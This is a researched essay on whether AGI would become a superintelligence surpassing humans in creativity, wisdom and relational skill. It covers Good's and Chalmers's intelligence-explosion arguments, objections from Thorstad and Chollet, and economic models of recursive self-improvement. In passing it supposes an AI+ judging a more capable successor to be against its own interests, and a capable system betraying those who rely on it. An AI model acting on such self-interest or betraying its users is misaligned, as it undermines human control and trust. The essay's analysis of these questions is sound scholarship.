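# Whether artificial general intelligence would develop into a superintelligence that surpasses humans in creativity and wisdom

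## What AGI, superintelligence, creativity and wisdom mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks about as well as people can. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every domain. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would soon far surpass human intelligence, and many forecasters still expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. Some expect it to excel at creative work, giving wise advice and dealing with people, as well as at mathematics and programming. How plausible that is depends partly on what the terms mean, and people have used them in rather different ways.

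### AGI and superintelligence

As Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can work wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

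Researchers differ on which people an AGI should be compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing an AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, separately for each of ten mental faculties. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, require an AGI to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of those tasks, because current models already are. On that view, moving from AGI to superintelligence would partly mean improving at the tasks where AGI is not yet superhuman.

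Cost also complicates the comparison. The discussion notes in *Superintelligence Reading Group* describe an AI that replaces almost every worker because it is cheap, while often doing a worse job. If taking over people's jobs were the test, farm machinery would have reached human level long ago, since almost everyone used to farm. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects comparison with humans altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That is a fair objection to the word "general", but it matters less when the question is whether AI would surpass humans, which requires comparing the two whatever humans' limits.

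The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given two influential definitions of superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people in nearly every field, including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he tentatively defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", without listing examples. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the later definition among many rival ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues repeat it almost word for word.

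Bostrom probably did not mean to drop wisdom. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he had counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence. Still, the 2014 wording is easier to satisfy. A system with no wisdom fails the 1998 definition, but someone could argue that it meets the 2014 one, either because "virtually all" allows an exception or two or because wisdom is partly a matter of values and so falls outside "cognitive performance".

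Either way, a definition cannot settle whether one system would acquire all these abilities. Bostrom's 1998 list sets out the abilities a system must have to be called a superintelligence. An AI that outclassed every physicist but gave foolish advice about marriage would not be a superintelligence in his sense, though its achievements in physics would be just as real. Genewein and colleagues apply the same rule to existing programs. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not count because each is superhuman in only one field.

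Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar than Bostrom. They want a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify the date because better tools make people more capable, so an undated human standard would keep rising. In 1998 Bostrom refused to call companies or the scientific community superintelligent because they are worse than a single person at many things (nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community"). An AI could therefore pass his test and fail the one from Genewein and colleagues.

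Bostrom also described a "weak superintelligence", which would have about the same abilities as a human brain but work much faster. It might read a library overnight but have only ordinary judgement about what it read.

### Continuation, speed and breadth

The view that AGI would naturally evolve into superintelligence combines three claims. The continuation claim is that AI would keep improving past human level. The speed claim is that it would do so quickly, where speed means the pace of progress, not how fast a machine thinks. The breadth claim is that the improvement would extend to creativity, wisdom and relational skill.

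Suppose that a company builds an AI which proves theorems, writes stories and counsels quarrelling families, each about as well as an ordinary adult. In one possible future, its successors take forty years to overtake every living mathematician, while their stories and their counsel stay ordinary. Continuation holds there, without speed or breadth. In another, the successors climb within six months from ordinary mathematics to the level of the best mathematician alive, and then stop for good. Progress was fast, but it never went past human level and never left mathematics. Or all three skills might improve together over forty years until they match the best people, and go no further, which is breadth alone. (Speed in the full sense does presuppose continuation. The six-month climb is fast progress that runs out at the human ceiling.)

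The word "naturally" doesn't specify who would do the work of turning AGI into superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement means that AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI, in repeated rounds, with or without human help. Self-sustaining acceleration is stricter, because progress must speed up through AI's contribution without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. A laboratory that uses its models to write its code is engaged in recursive self-improvement, but if it also doubles its staff and data centres every year, its accelerating progress is poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. An intelligence explosion is the rapid increase in capability that recursive self-improvement might cause.

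Much of that research aims at algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to train a model of a given capability. Here, narrow capabilities are the abilities that help to improve AI algorithms, and broad capabilities are those that matter across the rest of life and work. Hendrycks and colleagues define "recursive AI" as an AI that can run all of AI research and development without human input. They list it separately from AGI and superintelligence, and allow that such strategically relevant kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI. An AI might therefore transform AI research before it could match an educated adult in other fields.

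### Creativity

Creativity is the production of things that are both new and valuable, which excludes random strings of letters and copies of good poems. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) adds that "new" can mean new to the person who has the idea or new in human history. A child who works out a textbook theorem unaided is creative only in the first sense. The difference matters for AI models because they learn from an enormous amount of existing work, so an answer that surprises the user may have been published decades ago.

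Boden describes three ways in which people, or programs, reach new ideas:

- **Combining** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system.
- **Exploring** means moving about inside an accepted style to find what its rules permit. Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON did this, and Cohen rated it a better colourist than himself.
- **Transforming** changes one of the rules. Chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring, which opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

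There is no sharp line between exploring and transforming. Even a slight change to a rule permits something that was impossible before, so Boden leaves it to judgement whether a change is fundamental. She also points out that professional artists and scientists, including Mozart, spend most of their time exploring. An AI that only explored could therefore equal a great deal of human creative work. It is more doubtful that it could greatly exceed the best of that work, since the most admired cases include transformations.

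In 2009 Boden thought that combining ideas was the hardest kind of creativity for a computer, because no program had anything like an adult's knowledge of the world. Large language models have since acquired much of that knowledge from their training text, so her ranking may no longer hold. Her remarks on value hold up better. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she observes that it is fairly easy to make an art program transform its own rules. It is harder to state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to identify its good results, so a person usually chooses them. In drug design, by contrast, chemists can often write down the criteria and let the program apply them. She adds that many disputes about creativity are really about value.

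Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their ten faculties because quality is subjective and differs from field to field, and because novelty combined with quality may be a general feature of intelligent behaviour. They would instead test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as generating many distinct ideas. Psychologists call this ability divergent thinking, and it is their usual laboratory measure of creative potential. In a typical task, a person lists as many unusual uses for a brick as they can. Someone may do very well on such tasks without ever producing anything of value.

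### Wisdom and relational skill

Wisdom is good judgement on hard, uncertain questions of how to act and live, including awareness of one's own limits and of other people's perspectives. Psychologists have studied it for some forty years, and much of the work goes back to Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin, who treated wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. They asked people to think aloud about an invented dilemma, such as a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to marry at once. Trained raters then scored the answers on five criteria: factual knowledge about human life, practical know-how, attention to a person's stage of life and circumstances, acceptance that people hold different values, and the handling of uncertainty. People who simply say "no, she is too young" score worse than those who first ask whether the girl is gravely ill or lives where such marriages are customary.

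In Robert Sternberg's balance theory, from 1998, wisdom depends mainly on what a person uses knowledge for. A wise person applies practical, often unspoken knowledge towards a common good. This means balancing one's own interests against those of other people and the wider community, in the short and long term, and judging whether to adapt to a situation, change it or leave it. A swindler may know as much about human nature as a wise judge, but he isn't wise under this theory because he doesn't use that knowledge for a common good.

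In 2020 Igor Grossmann and other wisdom researchers tried to set out their field's shared view of wisdom. Their model has two parts. The first is moral aspiration, such as concern for a shared humanity and for truth. The second is a certain kind of metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking. The wise kind includes intellectual humility, looking at a matter from several viewpoints and fitting one's judgement to the context.

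All these accounts define wisdom as more than knowledge and quick reasoning. It also includes recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, taking other viewpoints seriously and attending to the particular case. The accounts differ on how far good values are part of the definition. The Berlin criteria include understanding other people's values, whereas Sternberg and Grossmann require a wise person to have moral aims. Bostrom's definition is looser than any of these. His 2014 book, as quoted on organism.earth's page *Nick Bostrom*, describes wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right". Whether a machine could be wise while pursuing bad ends therefore depends on the definition.

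Relational skill is the ability to understand, support, persuade and keep faith with other people. It covers what Bostrom called social skills. Burnell and colleagues include social cognition, the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately, among their ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues divide interpersonal skill among several headings. They put empathy under common sense, and theory of mind (the understanding that other people have their own beliefs and wishes) under reasoning. Such tests are best suited to measuring how well a system understands people. Keeping faith depends on conduct over time, and a con artist may understand people very well without doing it. Burnell and colleagues class what a system tends to do, including its willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values, as "propensities" rather than faculties, so a system could get the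 top score on all ten faculties and still betray the people who relied on it. The ten faculties include metacognition but not wisdom.

### How developers train current models

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and after each guess an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. The model picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument, along with much of what people have written about love and grief. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences or, for some tasks, a simple automatic check. A task is verifiable if somebody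 can check the result objectively and with little effort. For example, software such as Lean can confirm each step of a formal proof, and tests can check a program. A developer can run millions of such exercises without asking anyone's opinion. No comparable check exists for advice to a widow on whether to sell the family house. A grader who scores that advice today is scoring how good it sounds, because its quality may show only years later, and people may disagree about it even then.

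The strongest models of late 2026 are very uneven. Genewein and colleagues report that AI runs have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that the proof assistant Lean can check, and have found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Yet they judge current models not general enough to be AGI. It is harder to say how far the same models fall short in self-knowledge or in dealing with people, because good tests of metacognition and social cognition are still largely missing, as Burnell and colleagues found.

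## The argument that AGI leads to superintelligence

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, got from a definition to an intelligence explosion in two sentences. Set out as steps, his reasoning is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
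3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument begins with a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything. Such a machine is already a superintelligence, so the argument assumes what an argument about AGI needs to show. Good explained how a superintelligence would produce a greater one, but not how a machine of ordinary human ability would become a superintelligence.

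Good also defined ultraintelligence broadly. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes his remark that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while "man has the advantage in imagination". A machine that still lagged behind humans in imagination would not count as ultraintelligent, so the argument would not yet apply to it.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition, but Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes it. Good evidently did not think that great intelligence guaranteed good conduct towards people. He also thought that someone would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but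 that does not undermine his reasoning about what would happen once the machine was built.

### Chalmers's stricter version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the steps that Good left out. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

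1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He qualifies every line of the argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems.

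The question of what AGI would lead to already assumes premise 1. Chalmers supports premise 2 with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer neuron by neuron isn't extendible either, because a more faithful copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so premise 2 is probably easier to accept now than it was in 2010. Someone who rejects it would have to hold that human intelligence is close to the limit of what is possible or of what people can build. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come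 close to such a limit.

Premise 3 is a more careful form of Good's idea. The first machine that is more intelligent than its creator surpasses it by some margin δ, and Chalmers needs each machine in the series to be able to build another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. He derives this from what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

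How far intelligence would rise depends heavily on that thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis could fail, in which the gains keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Both series begin with a 10% gain, so seeing an AI build a slightly better AI would not tell us which series we were in.

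In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers recounts a schoolteacher's parody of Good's argument. The parody defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". One flaw is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better. Another is that human brains have limited capacity. Defenders of Good's argument therefore have to show that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects.

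Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that design ability rises with intelligence. Both objections seem right. Chalmers said in 2012 that the prospects for a full-blown intelligence explosion may depend largely on the thesis, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

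The meaning of "10% more intelligent" is also unclear. Chalmers concedes that any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds can almost certainly be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that the argument fails. He restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of much greater intelligence, which is reasonable but leaves what is being measured rather vague.

The series of machines also has no timetable. To get one, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems would run on much faster hardware than brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, gave the extreme version in 1996. He supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, as experienced by the researchers, and that the researchers are programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling then takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely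 many fit into four years. The laws of physics rule out infinitely many doublings, but not a great acceleration before physical limits are reached. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, because thinking faster is not the same as thinking better.

Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage. Others involve motives, since people might forbid the work, or an AI+ might see that creating a more capable successor was against its own interests. Chalmers considers motives the most likely obstacle. He therefore concludes only that superintelligence will follow if nobody prevents it and nothing essential runs out, which is a much weaker claim than that AGI would naturally turn into superintelligence.

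### Whether creativity and wisdom would rise too

Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need the notion of intelligence. It can instead use a self-amplifying capacity, which he calls G, where systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. His example is programming ability. If there is such a capacity and we can build a system with more of it than we have, the result is an explosion in G.

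Any other capacity, H, explodes only if it correlates with G. Chalmers requires only a fairly loose correlation, in which for every level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. He leaves open which capacities meet this condition, but says that wisdom, for example, might correlate less well with intelligence than calculation does. He also warns that abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines.

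This argument gives more reason to expect creativity than wisdom. An AI cannot keep designing better AI without producing new and valuable ideas in that field, so G itself includes some creativity, though an AI that is good at inventing training algorithms may not be good at writing novels. The link to wisdom is weaker, because a system can be superb at improving an algorithm without considering whether anyone should want the result. *Die Herausforderung der KI liegt jenseits der Singularität*, an essay from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), distinguishes intelligence, the ability to find the best solution for a given goal, from wisdom, which requires first considering whether the goal is the right one.

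Chalmers argues that the required correlation between G and H can be weaker in two ways. First, it needs to hold only within some type of system that we could build, not across all possible minds. Second, a system with G need not have H itself if it can create systems that do; for example, a brilliant but foolish AI engineer might still build a wise machine.

The second suggestion is promising for abilities that the builder can test. It is less convincing for wisdom, because a builder that cannot recognize good judgement cannot tell which of its designs have it. The builder would also have to want to make a wise machine. Chalmers makes this point about capacities in general.

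Even if the two capacities are correlated, the correlation may be too weak to matter in practice. Chalmers considers a case where a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G. If G grows 10% per generation, that would take 73 generations of uninterrupted gains, instead of the 49 needed if H rose as fast as G. If wisdom rose more slowly still, the process could reach a physical limit first, leaving machines that were much better at programming but only slightly wiser.

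### Getting past human level without self-improvement

AI could also pass human level without redesigning itself. The simplest way is to run the same program on faster computers. Developers could also run many copies, let the copies share what each has learned, or train the system for longer or on more material. None of these methods relies on the proportionality thesis.

In his reply to critics, Chalmers offers a fallback argument based on speed and numbers. Even if human thought were close to the best possible, he says, one could imagine a being that did in a second what took hundreds of geniuses five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, he argues, even if not as far as we are beyond mice.

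More training has already taken programs past human level in particular fields. Yudkowsky discusses the best-known case, the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AlphaGo started from a large store of recorded games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from scratch, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human. AlphaGo Zero did not design its own successor, and Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" for a machine that starts a chain of self-improvement, says he would not remotely call it one.

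People would find it hard to match an AGI's ability to share what it learns. If one copy of a program learns to diagnose a rare disease, its developers may be able to give that skill to all the others. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn human has to start learning from nothing, because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain into another.

These routes directly support the claim that AGI would lead to superintelligence. If a system already matches people across most tasks, a version that works a thousand times faster will beat them wherever time is the main constraint. The routes are much weaker evidence about the pace of progress. Copying a program takes minutes, so the first jump could be abrupt, but the next one needs more chips, electricity or training material. Outside industries supply these at their own pace, so this kind of growth is not self-sustaining.

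AI progress would also speed up by less than the increase in thinking or computing speed. Yudkowsky, who thinks an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments to run. He also guesses that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold.

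Adding more minds can also help less than expected. In a game billed as Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under the guidance of four masters. Yudkowsky attributes the result to the slowness of human speech, so copies of one program might cooperate better. But even copies that cooperate well could easily agree on a mediocre move if the program itself is a mediocre player.

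These routes would have mixed effects on wisdom. An AI that runs a thousand times faster can consider a family's dilemma from many more angles before it answers, but it would still have to wait as long as a human to see the results of its advice about a marriage or career. Sharing experience between copies may help more. If a million copies advised different families and pooled what happened over the following years, they would have more experience of how advice turns out than any human counsellor has ever had. This would be slow, and it would depend on families being willing to report back.

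### Thorstad's objection: the gains run out

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that it would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Most defenders of that claim assume that intelligence would grow faster than exponentially. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that a claim of growth on this scale would need extraordinary evidence.

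Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they got less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry made up for it by enormously increasing staff and spending. Thorstad argues that research slows because the remaining problems are harder, whoever works on them, so AIs doing research would face the same slowdown.

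He then discusses bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. Improving hardware means mining materials, building factories and generating power, and a single slow step can hold up the rest. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

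Thorstad also doubts that more computing power produces proportionately more intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent.

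Thorstad's own semiconductor example provides the best answer to the fishing argument. Chips kept improving for four decades even though research productivity fell, because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. Training human researchers is slow and expensive, but copying an AI researcher may not be. If better AI also supplies more research effort, progress could continue or even accelerate while each discovery gets harder. The outcome depends on how quickly research effort grows compared with how quickly ideas become harder to find.

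Yudkowsky addressed bottlenecks in a 2017 essay, years before Thorstad. He argues that intelligent agents look for ways around them, which is why the world economy kept growing after it reached the limits of medieval wheat farming. He also objects to treating "limited" as "small", since a limited process might still become ten times faster. This is a fair response to the claim that bottlenecks make rapid progress impossible, but it doesn't show that intelligence would rise a thousandfold, and an AI can't quickly think its way around the need for a chip factory.

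The argument from performance is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chess and Go programs also passed the best humans despite these supposedly poor returns, so returns evidently don't have to start slowing at the human level.

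Thorstad makes a much stronger case against rapid improvement than against continued improvement. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, but they are a problem for improvement by many orders of magnitude. An AI that greatly outperformed people in virtually every field would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, and that might require an improvement much smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

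### Chollet's objection: intelligence depends on its surroundings

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argues against the intelligence explosion. He holds that intelligence depends on a brain's surroundings as well as on the brain itself. He argues that a clever child who grows up in the jungle, without language or schooling, does not become a clever adult, and that very intelligent people do not gain correspondingly great power over the world. He adds that no single person could design an advanced AI, because doing so takes a civilization's books, computers and division of labour. Chollet infers that a machine with a superhuman brain would still be one component of a much larger system, and that the rest of the system would limit it.

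François Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" in an AI Podcast interview, but says that it typically does not produce an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. The economist Robin Hanson took a related position in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He expected AI to advance through many innovations spread across the economy instead of a sudden leap by one machine. QOSHE's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) likewise describes human intelligence as social, embodied and collective.

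Yudkowsky points out in his reply to Chollet that differences among people are a poor guide to what greater intelligence could achieve. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's, nor did it run ten thousand times faster. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would be wrong to infer that humans couldn't.

The other is AlphaGo Zero. Human skill at Go also depends on a culture, with centuries of recorded games and masters to learn from, that no individual could reinvent alone. The program did so in three days. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a more general system could not do the same with scientific reasoning. Chalmers adds that if bodies and cultures are essential to intelligence, engineers can give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems.

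Go, however, is a verifiable task. Every game ends with a winner, so a program that plays itself millions of times gets millions of correct results to learn from. A program could also simulate giving advice to millions of couples in conflict, but it would have to invent the outcomes, so it would have no comparable check on whether its advice was good.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that current models which criticize and rewrite their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and that without outside feedback they often make their reasoning worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, depends on external benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suspect that sustained self-improvement requires a system to have an adequate working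 description of itself, which they think current models lack. They base this hypothesis partly on an analogy with John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. Their review concerns systems that improve largely on their own, and a laboratory whose staff keep supplying tests and corrections is in a better position.

Chollet's objection therefore looks weak for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check its own work, but fairly strong for wisdom and relational skill. An AI can learn both from human writing, but it would probably need a great deal of new experience with people to go far beyond what that writing contains.

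### The objection that there is no single ladder

The phrase "past human level" suggests a single scale of intelligence, with mice near the bottom, people further up and superintelligence above them. Some researchers think this picture is mistaken. The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2026), in *Complementary Intelligence*, considers it harmful to treat intelligence as one dimension. In his view, the differences that matter are qualitative, both between humans and machines and between approaches to AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out an oddity in how the futurist Ray Kurzweil uses such a scale. He ranks narrow AI below humans because people can do a much wider range of things, even though narrow AI matches or beats them at its particular task.

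Chollet had made a similar argument using the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world isn't a sample of all possible problems but has regularities, and some methods pick up more of them than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% probability suits one particular coin, while a rule that estimates the probability from past tosses suits almost any biased coin. A person can do better still by noticing that the tosses follow a repeating pattern. Each of these methods handles a wider range of situations than the one before, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that handles a wider range than people do.

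That reply defends ranking systems by generality, at least when the differences are large. Chalmers's reformulation is a more complete reply because it never mentions general intelligence. If programming ability amplifies itself, it can grow explosively whether or not one system can be more intelligent overall than another. The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a related complaint, that any human measure of intelligence will be biased towards humans. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

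This allows AI to continue past human level in each ability, but makes it much harder to argue that AI would surpass humans across the board. If intelligence were a single scale, a machine that surpassed us in programming would have surpassed us in everything, but when abilities are measured separately, its programming doesn't show how well it writes fiction or comforts the bereaved, unless there is separate evidence that the abilities rise together. An AI could be far better than the best programmers, level with a good novelist and less sensible than most people, and there would be no answer to whether it had passed human level overall.

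## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Economists already had a model that weighs growing research effort against the increasing difficulty of new discoveries, and several researchers have now applied it to AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build up the feedback loop one link at a time. (Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do.)

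### Research without AI

These models start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research. Here, A stands for algorithmic efficiency. A simple measure of it is how much training a model needs to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms had cut the training needed 700-fold by 2026, so A had risen 700-fold.

In Jones's model, annual progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and on A itself:

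progress per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the effect Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond.

Both exponents on the right-hand side are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If 1 − β is 0.4, for example, a 1% rise in A brings 0.4% more progress per year. Each doubling of A takes twice as much progress as the one before, so the growth rate rises only if 1 − β, the "self-feedback" elasticity, is above 1. At 1 the growth rate stays constant, and below 1 it falls. With an elasticity of 0.4 and a fixed number of researchers, ten doublings of A would cut the growth rate to 1/64 of its original value.

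In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found elasticities well below 1, which fits the falling research productivity that Thorstad described.

### Adding AI to the loop

Cunningham and colleagues then assume that AI does some of the research. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which finds more improvements to the algorithms. They calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. For example, if a 1% gain in efficiency makes the next model 1% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability brings 0.5% more progress per year, the loop has a strength of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

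Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with staff and computing power held fixed, is:

self-feedback elasticity + product of the elasticities round the AI loop > 1

The table shows four cases with invented numbers. In each case, efficiency doubles ten times, to about a thousand times its starting level, and the first doubling takes one year.

| Self-feedback | AI loop | Total | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for all ten |
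|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | one sixty-fourth | 122 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | half | 13.9 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | unchanged | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | double | 7.5 years |

A total of 0.9 is below 1, the threshold above which progress speeds up on its own. It still brings a thousandfold improvement in under fourteen years, compared with more than a century without AI. Progress that is slowing down can therefore still be fast and continue for a very long time.

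The condition also exposes a gap in Good's argument, because a machine could do all the research on its successors and still leave the total below 1 if each improvement made the next sufficiently harder. Full automation is not necessary either, because AI that assists human researchers could push the total above 1 if its help grew quickly enough with its capability.

This condition largely avoids Chalmers's problem of choosing a scale for intelligence. Stretching the scale of capability increases the number of units gained from a given improvement in efficiency, but each unit then contributes less to research, so the product of the two stays the same.

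The real elasticities are hard to estimate. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that in 2026 the loop was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but getting stronger.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. In its toy model, one AGI writes one research paper a month. After a certain number of papers, efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run twice as many AGIs.

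Suppose that the first doubling takes two papers, the second six and the third eighteen. The AGIs need 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, so progress slows even though there are more and more of them. Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the previous one. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but its difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the first.

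Eth and Davidson measure the balance with r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In Jones's model r equals λ/β, so this condition is equivalent to the one from Cunningham and colleagues. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, the AI loop has a strength of λ. With β at 0.6, the 0.9 case in the table has an r of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the 1.1 case has an r of about 1.17.

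They also show how much r matters by imagining that software doubles in a month when AI first takes over the research. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and software still improves about thirtyfold within the first year. If r is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

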